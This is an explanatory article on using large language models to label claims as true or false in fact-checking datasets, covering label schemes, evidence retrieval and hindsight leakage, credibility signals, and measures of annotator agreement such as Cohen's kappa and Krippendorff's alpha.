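# Using large language models to label claims as true or false in fact-checking datasets

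## Why would anyone let a language model decide which claims are true?

A fact-checking dataset is a collection of claims, each with a truth label, which is a verdict on whether the claim is true. Researchers use these datasets to build and test software that spots false statements, and sometimes to study how common false statements are. A claim is a short statement that someone could in principle show to be true or false. Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, and classed texts of one or two sentences as claims and anything longer as paragraphs. Many datasets also record who made the claim, when, and which documents support the label.

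*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) cites Donald Trump's claim, in the speech announcing his run for president, that US gross domestic product had just come in below zero and that this never happens. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website, found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years and rated the statement "Pants on Fire", the lowest grade on its scale. The statement and the grade form one entry in Wang's dataset, LIAR.

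A journalist did the work in that case, but researchers now often give it to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They show the model a claim, ask for a verdict and store the answer as the truth label. A model used this way is called a labeller model. An expert label comes from a professional fact-checker, or from a trained annotator with access to evidence. Although language models are themselves a well-known source of false statements, researchers use them as labellers mostly because there are far more claims than expert labels.

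### The labels on offer

The simplest scheme has two labels, true and false. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used three: supported, refuted, and not enough information, the last for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Other schemes grade claims by how true they are. PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Mostly False was called "Barely True" until 2011, when, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), PolitiFact renamed it to reduce misreadings. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study of claims that users sent to a fact-checking platform, has a five-point scale from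 True to False, with Mixed in the middle and no option to abstain.

The labels "mixed" and "not enough information" are easy to confuse. A mixed claim is partly right and partly wrong. "Not enough information" describes the evidence, so a claim with that label may still be true. Thorne and colleagues' instructions to their annotators give the example of the claim that Shakira is Canadian, when the only evidence is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The correct label under the instructions is "not enough information", although most people would call the claim false, because the sentence does not rule out her holding both citizenships.

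Researchers also convert one rating scheme into another, which can change a label without anyone rechecking the claim. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) splits LIAR's six ratings evenly into two labels, so that Half True becomes "true" and Barely True becomes "false". Thibault and colleagues merged dozens of datasets into a common scheme of true, false, mixed and unknown, and put partly true claims under "mixed". The same half-true statement can therefore count as true in one experiment and as mixed in another.

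Convenience is another reason. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of claims taken from language models' own answers, at first included a neutral label. The labeller model rarely used it, and it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the researchers dropped it and had everything relabelled as factual or non-factual. This makes the annotators agree more, but it also means that claims nobody could settle must be given one of those two labels.

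### Where expert labels come from

One source of labels is the archive of a fact-checking organisation. Wang's LIAR dataset contains 12,836 short statements with the ratings PolitiFact's editors gave them. Using these ratings saves the researcher work, because journalists have already done the reading and made the phone calls.

The other source is annotators who look at evidence themselves. For FEVER, annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then searched Wikipedia for evidence supporting or refuting each claim. They were told to spend no more than two or three minutes on each, but even at one minute per claim, the work would take about 3,000 hours.

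AVeriTeC combines the two sources and shows how much labour a careful label can take. Schlichtkrull and colleagues began with 8,000 articles from fact-checking organisations. One annotator extracted the claim from an article and added any context it needed to stand alone. A second broke the check into questions, answered them from web pages without using the fact-checking article as evidence, and gave a verdict. A third saw only the claim, questions and answers, and gave another verdict. When the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts differed again, the researchers discarded the claim. After this and several other filters, 4,568 claims remained.

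### Claims that nobody has checked

Both sources cover few claims outside the archives. New social media posts are the clearest example, and X (formerly Twitter) offers a way to measure the gap. Users can tag Grok, X's AI assistant, under a post and ask whether the post is true. X also runs Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

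Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, sampled such questions to Grok from January and February 2026 and looked up the posts in the Community Notes records. Of 29,294 posts, 24,729 (84.4%) had no Community Note. Volunteers had written at least one note on the other 4,565, but X was displaying a note on only 968, or 3.3% of the sample. The records date from October, so every post had had at least seven months to attract a note, and slowness does not explain the low coverage. Coverage of ordinary posts is presumably even lower, since somebody doubted these posts enough to ask about them.

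The figure is an imperfect measure of missing labels because Wack and Warren counted only notes, and a professional fact-checker may have covered some of the same claims elsewhere. Notes also differ from truth labels, since their writers classify posts as misleading or not misleading. X never displays notes of the second kind, so volunteers have little reason to confirm that a post is accurate. Still, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) also found few notes in an earlier study, *Asking Grok*. They examined 69,157 posts under which users had called on Grok between March and May 2025, and found a note on 4.9% of them. Their sample included jokes and requests for pictures as well as questions of fact; among posts where the user wanted something verified, the share was about 10%. The median first note arrived 10 hours after the post, and the median first note that raters found helpful took 21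 hours. A researcher who wants labels for a dataset like *MASH* (2025), which contains 59,607 posts about hurricanes from Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, cannot expect to find them ready-made.

Claims that users submit to a checking service also lack human verdicts. Lenz Research used the 1,000 most recent eligible submissions to its platform, partly because no human had given a verdict on them. AVeriTeC, by contrast, has been public since 2023, so current models have probably seen its claims and answers in training and could be recalling the answers instead of assessing the claims.

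Language models also produce claims themselves, and a chatbot's answer to one question may contain a dozen factual statements in wording that no fact-checker has seen. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected two model answers to each of 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Professional annotators had to check every claim from scratch, at about 7.50 US dollars each.

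By contrast, a GPT model labelled the entire MUCH dataset for roughly 50 dollars. The researchers estimated that people would have needed about 100 hours, even at 350 claims an hour. That is about ten seconds per claim, which is enough time to read it but hardly enough to investigate it.

Researchers can train a system on old verdicts and use it to label new claims, but the old verdicts are a lopsided sample because journalists tend to pick claims that look false. Wack and Warren examined 115,952 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that 8% were "true". In Niwa and colleagues' model answers, by contrast, 79% of the claims that evidence could settle were correct.

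### Copying, comparing and judging

When someone reports that a language model is good at fact-checking, the model may have been doing any of three rather different jobs.

It may have been copying. If a fact-checker has already published a verdict, the model only needs to find the article and repeat the conclusion. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, show how much easier this is. They asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings and measured success by macro-F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues take this as evidence that models reason well once they have good information.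 But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the right summary was among the top three for 96% of claims, so a model could do very well by matching the claim to its summary and reading off the last few words. (The models are old by now, and the low scores say little about current ones.)

Web search makes it even harder to tell whether a model is judging a claim or repeating a published verdict. GPT-4o gained 0.50 with search, and 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. Researchers who want to measure judgement therefore try to keep published verdicts away from the model. For *VeriTaS* (2026), annotators discarded any claim whose wording hinted at the verdict, and Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites from their evidence. A few verdicts still get through. Lenz Research excluded its own site from the search tools of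 four of its five models, and in 10 of 5,000 runs a model still cited Lenz's verdict on the claim in question.

A different job is to compare a claim with supplied evidence. FEVER's annotators did this after they had selected their sentences. They judged whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim, setting aside their own knowledge. The label then describes how the claim relates to the evidence, so it can be correct even if the evidence is wrong.

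The remaining job is to judge a claim when there is no verdict to copy and nobody has laid out the evidence. Most of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample are like this, and judging such claims is the main subject from here on. The model can answer from its internal knowledge alone, which is closed-book labelling, or it can search for evidence and decide what counts. Closed-book labelling is hard. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts review claims from 29 datasets, and every expert found that at least half the claims were impossible to assess properly without looking something up.

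Whether a claim is true can depend on the date, so a label needs a reference time, the date for which the claim is judged. Niwa and colleagues give the example of whether Alice is the chief executive of Company X. In their benchmark, 46% of the questions have answers that can change.

Some projects mix comparison against a supplied answer with the model's own judgement. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled other models' answers as true, false or uncertain. The prompt included a "possible" correct answer and an instruction to use the model's own knowledge as well, so nobody can tell afterwards how much each contributed to the labels.

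### What the labels are for

How accurate a label has to be depends on how it will be used. One use is to train another system, often a smaller and cheaper one, to tell true claims from false. Training can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels if they are scattered at random, but it does much worse when they follow a pattern. Thibault and colleagues found that nearly all tweets mentioning politicians in the TruthSeeker2023 dataset are labeled "false", so a classifier could learn to treat naming a politician as a sign of falsehood. Someone assembling training data can at least leave out doubtful claims. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, the researchers reviewed claims that GPT-4o-mini had marked uncertain and discarded some.

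Another use is to measure how common falsehood is. Wack and Warren did this with Grok's verdicts: of the 19,042 posts that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. They then had a model from the company Perplexity judge the posts behind a sample of 600 queries. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of the false ones. The models disagreed on roughly one post in six, but the share of true posts was still about half (50.2%) with Perplexity's verdicts as the reference. Errors in a count can cancel, because a true post labelled false offsets a false post labelled true. This check would not reveal errors that both models share.

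The most demanding use of a dataset is scoring a fact-checking system. Researchers compare the output of this scored system with the dataset's labels. The label they treat as correct is the reference label, whether an expert or a model supplied it. Errors in the reference labels do not cancel out, because a correct system loses a point both when a true claim is labelled false and when a false claim is labelled true. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong in a dataset with only true and false labels, a system that gets every claim right scores 95%, while a system that makes exactly the labeller model's mistakes scores 100%. Competing methods are often only a couple of percentage points apart, and Thibault and colleagues warn that noisy data is especially dangerous for comparisons that close.

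Leaving out the doubtful claims does not help much either, because the test then only measures how systems do on easy claims. A good test set will usually show that a system was badly trained, but no later step will show that the test set itself is bad unless someone goes back and checks the labels by hand.

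## How does a model produce a truth label, step by step?

Before asking a model for a verdict, researchers collect claims, rewrite them into a form that can be judged, define the labels, and decide what evidence the model will get. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a wrong label even if the model reads and reasons perfectly.

We can follow an invented example through the whole process. On 9 March 2026, a resident of the town of Ardleby posts a photo of a closed bridge with the words "They've shut it AGAIN. Third time this year. What a disgrace." The town has closed the bridge only twice by then, in January and in March, so the post is wrong when the resident writes it. The town closes the bridge a third time in April, so anyone who checks the post in May will find news of a third closure.

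### From a post to a claim

Researchers often collect posts by keyword, which brings in many irrelevant ones. A search for "hurricane", for example, also finds posts about the Miami Hurricanes football team. For *MASH*, the hurricane dataset, a keyword search returned 82,095 posts, and the filtering step removed 22,488 of them as off-topic.

The bridge post is on topic, but it has to be rewritten before anyone can judge it, because "they" and "it" could refer to anything. Niwa and colleagues used a small Llama model for this kind of rewriting when they built their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench. The model split each sentence of a chatbot's answer into single statements, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, and restored missing times, causes and comparisons. It then added any unstated background that each statement depended on and checked that the result was concrete enough to verify.

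The same steps turn the bridge post into two claims. The first, that the town of Ardleby closed the Mill Street Bridge in early March 2026, is true. The second is that the town closed the bridge three times between 1 January and 9 March 2026. The rest of this example follows the second claim.

Rewriting is risky because the model may guess the wrong name for the bridge, and the dataset would then contain a label for a claim that nobody made. A sample prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model fill in a name only if the full form appears in the surrounding text, and requires it to stop if several readings remain possible. This loses some real claims, but omitting a claim does less damage than labeling the wrong one.

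The filter removes "What a disgrace" because it is an opinion, but filters of this kind miss many claims that can't be checked. Niwa and colleagues' annotators found that 175 of the 1,913 claims (9%) could not be called true or false even in principle, although the Llama model had already checked every claim for verifiability. Some were value judgements, and some were statements by a chatbot about what it could or could not discuss. Others were too vague. For example, nobody can check whether Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students, but a budget of 22.2 billion yen is easy to check.

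It can be hard to tell from the wording alone whether a claim is checkable, so *ContextClaim* (2026) proposes first looking up background on the people and things it mentions. Some projects also filter out claims that are checkable but not worth checking. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a model and human annotators together sorted claims by whether they deserved a check, and three experts then annotated the whole dataset without the model. The two methods put similar shares of claims into each category. That alone is weak evidence that the methods agree, since they could have put different claims in each category.

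### Defining the labels and the date

The model now needs a prompt. A short one for the bridge claim might look like this:

The model receives a claim, the text of the retrieved pages, and instructions for judging the claim. For example, the claim might be that the town of Ardleby closed the Mill Street Bridge three times between 1 January and 9 March 2026. The instructions tell the model to judge the claim as of 9 March 2026 using only the evidence provided, explain its reasoning in two or three sentences, and then choose one label. The label is "supported" if the evidence shows that the claim is correct, "refuted" if the evidence shows that it is incorrect, and "not enough information" if the evidence does not settle the matter.

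Small differences in the definitions can change the label. MASH gives each post one label, and its prompt defines a post as false if any part of it is inaccurate. The whole bridge post is false under that rule, but half of it would be labeled true if each claim were labeled separately.

Claims that something has not happened need a separate rule. One claim in JSFactCheckBench was that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Niwa and colleagues told their annotators to mark such a claim "supported" if none of the candidate pages mentioned an announcement. Their prompt for the models doesn't include this rule, so a model that follows the prompt literally could answer "not enough information" and be marked wrong.

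The prompt should also include the reference time. Writing the dates into the bridge claim removes most of the ambiguity, but a present-tense claim, such as "ambulances in Japan are free", still needs a reference time.

A separate choice is how recent the evidence may be. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020, Facebook was removing posts that made this claim, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. What people knew about the virus's origin had changed in between, but the origin itself had not. In the bridge example, by contrast, the number of closures itself changed.

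Evidence published after a claim can help a researcher label it correctly. If the town publishes a dated list of closures in May, that list is the best evidence about the situation on 9 March, and the researcher should use it. But a system being scored on the claim has a much easier job with that list than a fact-checker had on the day of the post.

### Supplying the evidence

In closed-book labelling, the prompt contains no evidence. If the model's training data never mentioned Ardleby, the model should answer "not enough information", and any other label would be a guess.

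Otherwise, researchers collect documents for the model or let it search for them. For each claim in JSFactCheckBench, a model wrote a keyword query, and the researchers took the top 30 search results. They kept only pages from 1,397 approved domains, such as those of government bodies, universities, companies and newspapers, and chose up to ten per claim. An approved list keeps out anonymous blogs but also misses anything that only a blog reported. Even with these pages, annotators could not settle 559 claims (29%). Only two claims had no candidate page, so failed searches explain almost none of the unsettled claims.

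Pages from after the claim are hard to keep out of search results. For the QuanTemp++ dataset, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites and used the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave away the answer. Later information can get through because publishers update old pages and old articles carry links to newer stories. A January article about the Mill Street Bridge could have a link to "Bridge closes for third time this year", and that headline would be enough to change the label.

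Lu and Setiawan measured how accuracy changes when a model can use pages published after the claim. They recovered publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC and had the open model Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 of the dataset's claims. Accuracy was 78.2% with only pages dated before the claim and 84.4% when later pages were included, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding.

Not all of that gain is hindsight. Lu and Setiawan found no page with an earlier date for 54% of the claims, so the model had no evidence for those claims in the stricter condition. For claims with earlier pages, the gain was 3.1 points. Even this probably overestimates the effect of hindsight, because the stricter condition also excludes pages whose dates they could not recover. On QuanTemp++ they found no measurable gain, and only about 4% of its evidence came from after the claim. The date filter may therefore have worked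 better there than the forecasting test suggests, although a publication date does not show whether a page was later updated.

No filter removes what a model learned in training. When Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen the claims without evidence and replaced names with placeholders, the share of true claims that it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. With the names included, for instance, it had labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as true with complete confidence. Part of the drop is unsurprising, since nobody could verify a claim about an unnamed person. To separate this effect from that of memory, they ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, a model trained before nearly all of the events, and found no such drop. The comparison is weak because GPT-2-XL was less accurate than a program that always answers "false". Still, it is safer to assume that a model asked to judge a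 claim as of an earlier date will use whatever it learned in training.

### Getting a verdict

Suppose the search for the bridge finds three pages from before 9 March: a notice of the January closure, a notice of the March closure, and a council page listing two closures so far this year. The correct label is "refuted". If the search had found only the two notices, "not enough information" would be the better answer, because a third closure might have happened without a notice.

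Under the sample prompt, the model writes its reasoning before the label. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so the label can draw on reasoning that comes before it but not on an explanation that comes after. MASH's answer format puts the judgement before the reason, so the reasons probably did little to improve the labels, though they may be useful to a human reviewer.

More reasoning also does not help much if the facts are missing. When DeVerna and colleagues tested models on PolitiFact claims without supplying evidence, reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher in macro-F1 on average than comparable standard models, and one of them scored lower. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may have changed, but reasoning still cannot supply a missing fact, such as how often Ardleby closed its bridge.

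A program then has to extract the label from the answer. This is usually easy, but DeVerna and colleagues got 1,035 malformed answers from six models and had to use another model to recover the labels.

Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, researchers often ask more than once. To label posts by relevance and topic, MASH asked the model three times and accepted the label if all three answers matched. If they didn't, it gave the model its own earlier arguments for each side and asked three more times. If the answers still differed, human annotators discussed the post and chose the label. Repetition is a good way to find claims on which the model's answers vary, but it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes every time. A model that takes the April headline as evidence about March may well do so in all three runs. Other projects take a vote among several models, and most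 have people review at least a sample of the results.

### Labelling 59,607 hurricane posts

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, produced MASH's truth labels. The posts date from September to November 2024 and mostly concern Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The model's knowledge ended in August 2024, so it could not label them from memory, and the researchers gave it access to Google Search. Google strictly limits how often users can call this function, so each post got only one round of labelling instead of the repeated questioning.

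Gemini was prompted to examine a post's text, images and video together, search for reliable sources such as government agencies and major news outlets, and return a label with an explanation and links. The label "unverifiable" was for personal experiences and for posts on which Gemini found no trustworthy source.

| Label | Reddit | TikTok | YouTube | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7,304 (74%) | 33,440 (70%) | 1,352 (77%) | 42,096 (71%) |
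| False | 746 (7%) | 8,682 (18%) | 324 (18%) | 9,752 (16%) |
| Unverifiable | 1,878 (19%) | 5,793 (12%) | 88 (5%) | 7,759 (13%) |

Three members of the research team then checked the labels on 500 posts from each platform. Their majority view matched Gemini's label on 95% of the Reddit posts, 92% of the TikTok posts and 97% of the YouTube posts. They checked only posts labelled "true" or "false", not the 7,759 that Gemini called unverifiable. They were also verifying existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

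The search function also may not have worked properly. DeVerna and colleagues tested the same model, with search enabled, on about 6,100 claims, and only 14 of its answers contained a link. The model also scored lower with search than without. But MASH's prompt explicitly required links, which may have made the model search more often.

The prompt sets no reference time either. A post that gave the correct death toll on the morning after the storm could look false next to the final toll. The share of false posts peaked at around 40% during the hurricanes and then settled at about 20%. The researchers plausibly attribute the peak to people sharing information in a hurry, but some of those posts may have been accurate at the time.

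### Adding up credibility signals

A less direct approach is to ask the model about an article's credibility signals instead of asking for a verdict. Journalists judge an unfamiliar article partly by such signals, which include whether it cites experts or uses sensational language. In *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) had language models look for 18 of these signals in news articles, then combined the answers statistically.

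For each signal, the language model answers an open question about the article, and a second step turns the answer into yes, no or abstain. The result is a table with one row per article and 18 columns. A statistical program called a label model then estimates how much weight to give each column, without being given the correct verdict for any article.

This is possible because accurate signals tend to agree with each other. Suppose three signals, A, B and C, never abstain, are as accurate on true articles as on false ones, and make their mistakes independently. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If A and B agree on 74% of articles, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, applying this formula to each pair gives three equations with three unknowns. The only solution in which every signal is better than chance is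 that A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, so A's vote should count most. Leite and colleagues' label model applies the same idea to 18 signals with a more elaborate calculation.

The assumption that the signals make mistakes independently is doubtful here. Sensational and emotional language usually occur together, and the same language model answers every question, so several signals can make the same mistake and their agreement can look like accuracy.

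On a set of articles that included pro-Kremlin disinformation, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 when the researchers asked directly whether an article contained misinformation, and 0.74 when they combined its signals. Training a separate text classifier on the combined labels raised the score to 0.99, but each article came with its publisher's name, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise outlets. On articles about the Syrian war, the best version reached only 0.55, which is close to guessing.

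The 2025 journal article *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* reports better results from a revised method that uses 19 signals. Across four news datasets, a Llama 2 model averaged 0.57 when asked directly and 0.78 when it used the signals. It wrongly flagged 11% of the true articles and missed 33% of the false ones. The false articles it caught triggered 7.6 signals on average, compared with fewer than one for those it missed, so it tends to miss false articles written in sober prose.

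Leite and colleagues designed the method for whole articles and left open whether it would work on single claims, which have no headline and rarely cite anyone. The bridge post shows why it might not. Its capital letters and angry tone both count towards "false", and the post is false. But if the resident had written "second time this year", the post would have been true and the signals would have been the same.

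### How much the inputs matter

For JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues recorded both the passage that decided each label and all the pages the annotators had in front of them, so researchers can directly compare what a model does with different inputs. Three professional annotators independently judged every claim. Each judgment took about three minutes and cost about $2.50, for a total of $7.50 per claim. The whole job took 294 hours and cost $14,632. If only one annotator found evidence that settled a claim, the label was based on that evidence.

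Niwa and colleagues then tested six models on the 1,738 claims that could be evaluated. The table gives the macro-F1 scores of the two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, when the prompt included no reference time. Random guessing would score 0.313.

| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 |
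| A long extract from the page with that passage | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Short extracts from up to ten candidate pages | 0.700 | 0.705 |

Giving the models the deciding passage raised GPT-5.1's score by 0.22 and Sonnet 5's by 0.15. Both lost some of this gain when they had to find the passage within a longer text, and almost nothing more when they had to choose among ten pages. The four smaller Japanese models in the test scored between 0.69 and 0.75 with the passage alone, nearly as well as the commercial models, but between 0.46 and 0.62 when they had to choose among the pages.

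This test is easier than a real search because Niwa and colleagues took each extract from the page the annotators had cited and made sure it included the deciding passage. A model that has to search for evidence may never find the right page, or may retrieve the wrong part of it.

Adding the reference time changed macro-F1 by at most 0.063, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the six models, which did not include GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5. This effect is surprisingly small, given that the answers to nearly half of the questions can change. But the reference time was the date the researchers collected the evidence, so the models had no later pages to disregard. The bridge claim would be a harder test because the model would have to disregard a true report of a third closure.

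Showing the models more context made their labels worse. Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full chatbot answer that the claim came from, and told the models to use them only to work out what the claim referred to. When LLM-jp-4, one of the Japanese models, saw the deciding passage without this context, it labelled 54% of claims "supported", close to the 53% that actually had that label. With the added context, it labelled 93% "supported", and its macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370. It apparently treated the chatbot's answer as evidence for the claims in it. Macro-F1 fell by similar amounts for the other three Japanese models, but by only 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for Sonnet 5.

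This is awkward because the name of the bridge often appears only in the surrounding text. A sensible approach, at least with smaller models, is to use that text when rewriting the claim and then leave it out when prompting for the verdict.

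## How is agreement measured, and how well do humans agree with each other?

Gemini's labels for the hurricane posts matched the reviewers' majority view on 92% to 97% of the posts they checked. How good that is depends on how many labels would match by chance and how often two careful people would agree about the same posts.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the confusion matrix

Raw agreement is the share of claims to which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when one labeller cannot tell true claims from false ones. If 90% of the claims in a dataset are true, a program that labels every claim "true" matches a perfect labeller on 90% of them.

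Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*C* is the agreement we would expect if each labeller kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose Ana and Ben both label the same 100 claims and agree on 90 of them. If each calls 90 claims true and 10 false, they would both say "true" by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both say "false" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each instead calls 50 claims true and 50 false, and they still agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

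A confusion matrix, which counts every combination of labels, shows where the difference comes from. Here are the matrices for both cases side by side:

| | Mostly true: Ben says true | Mostly true: Ben says false | Even split: Ben says true | Even split: Ben says false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says true | 85 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Ana says false | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

When most labels are "true", Ben agrees with only 5 of Ana's 10 "false" labels. When the labels are evenly split, he agrees with 45 of her 50. The first result is poor for anyone trying to find false claims, but the raw agreement of 90% doesn't show this.

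Kappa doesn't show which labels the labellers confuse, or whether one of them says "false" more often than the other. It also depends on the mix of labels, so kappas from a lopsided dataset and a balanced one are hard to compare. In its basic form, it treats a disagreement between "true" and "mostly true" as equal to one between "true" and "false". The confusion matrix keeps all of this detail, but it covers only two labellers at a time, and with PolitiFact's six ratings it has 36 cells, most of them nearly empty in a small sample.

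Wack and Warren had two people label 100 of Grok's replies by whether Grok had called the post true, called it false, given a mixed answer or declined to answer. The two agreed on 84% of the replies (kappa 0.76). They disagreed on only one of the 72 replies that both labeled as true or false (kappa 0.97). The other 15 disagreements were among the 28 replies that at least one of them labeled as mixed or declined. Their task was easier than fact-checking, since they only had to decide what Grok had said, not whether it was right.

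None of these measures shows whether a label is correct, since two labellers can share a mistake.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Many datasets have more than two labellers, and not everyone labels every claim. Krippendorff's alpha handles both situations. It compares the disagreement between labels on the same claim (*D*ₒ) with the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset (*D*ₑ):

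α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how much each kind of mismatch counts. In the simplest version, every mismatch counts as 1. On a scale of true, mixed and false, researchers often square the distance between labels instead, so "true" against "mixed" counts as 1 and "true" against "false" counts as 4.

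Suppose two people label 100 claims on that scale and disagree on 10, and 40% of all their labels are "true", 20% "mixed" and 40% "false". If every disagreement counts the same, alpha is 0.84 whichever labels the 10 disagreements involve. With squared distances, alpha is 0.94 if all 10 are between "mixed" and one of the other two labels, and 0.75 if all 10 are between "true" and "false".

The weighting is useful, but two researchers can correctly report 0.84 and 0.94 for the same labels, depending on the weighting they choose. Weighting also requires ordered labels, and "not enough information" has no natural place between true and false. Alpha is also an average, so a dataset with many easy claims and a few very hard ones can have the same alpha as a dataset of moderately hard claims.

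### What a validation sample can establish

Researchers usually check a model's labels on a validation sample, a subset of the claims that people also label. If they draw 100 claims at random and 90 of the model's labels match people's, the 95% interval for agreement over the whole dataset runs from about 83% to 94%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many claims. With 360 matches out of 400, for example, it runs from 87% to 93%.

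Agreement estimates are much less precise for rare labels. If the model labelled only 10 of those 100 claims "false" and people agreed with 5 of the 10, the interval for agreement on "false" labels would run from 24% to 76%, which is too wide to be very useful. The interval also accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled, not for annotators' mistakes or a sample that wasn't random.

Researchers can learn more about a rare label by balancing the sample by the model's own verdicts, checking as many "false" labels as "true" ones. This is reasonable, but agreement in such a sample doesn't estimate agreement over the whole dataset. Suppose a model labels 9,000 claims "true" and 1,000 "false". Researchers check 100 of each, and people agree with 95 of the "true" labels and 60 of the "false" ones. Agreement in the sample is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. But "false" labels make up half of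 the sample and only a tenth of the dataset. Weighting each label by how common it is gives an estimate for the whole dataset of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

The same sample overstates the share of false claims the model catches. People called 65 of the 200 claims false, and the model had labeled 60 of those false, or 92%. Scaling up to the whole dataset turns the 5 misses among 100 "true" labels into 450 among 9,000 and the 60 catches into 600, so the model catches only about 57% of the false claims.

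Wack and Warren compared Grok with Perplexity's model on a balanced sample of 200 queries for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts. They reported agreement separately for each verdict, so the balancing did not distort their figures. An overall figure would have needed weights, because mixed verdicts were a third of the sample but only a fifth of Grok's verdicts on all answered posts. A figure combining only true and false verdicts would barely have needed them, because Grok gave the two almost equally often.

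Balancing a sample by other features can also distort measured agreement. MASH's reviewers checked the same number of posts from each platform, although most of the dataset came from TikTok, where agreement was lowest. Average agreement across the three platforms is 95%, but it falls to 93% when each platform is weighted by its number of true and false labels.

### How well annotators agree

In AVeriTeC, the dataset built from fact-checkers' articles, new annotators searched for evidence and chose verdicts again for 100 claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.619 for the four labels, using Randolph's free-marginal version. This version takes chance agreement to be 0.25, the rate expected if annotators picked each label at random and equally often, so a kappa of 0.619 implies the same verdict on about 71% of the claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose it because they considered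 it more suitable for unbalanced data, and nearly 60% of the claims are refuted. They also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.503, which bases chance agreement on the actual proportions of the labels.

With only 100 claims, that 71% has an interval of roughly 61% to 79%, so the free-marginal kappa could be from about 0.5 to 0.7. The 71% is probably also higher than agreement on claims in general, because the dataset no longer contained the claims on which verdicts had differed twice, and the annotators in both groups worked from the same published fact-check. Although the claims came from 50 fact-checking organisations, the figure measures agreement between annotators who worked through Appen, a data-labelling company, rather than between professional fact-checkers.

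Annotators often reached the same verdict using different evidence. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one looked up the country's rank in Africa for alcohol consumption (ninth of 53), and another looked up the average consumption per person (7.1 litres).

In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) turned yes/no questions from real search queries into claims. They gave crowd workers the evidence instead of having them search for it, and the workers judged each claim against Wikipedia passages of up to 20 sentences. The labels were supporting, refuting and neutral (the equivalent of "not enough information"). Alpha over all passages was 0.488.

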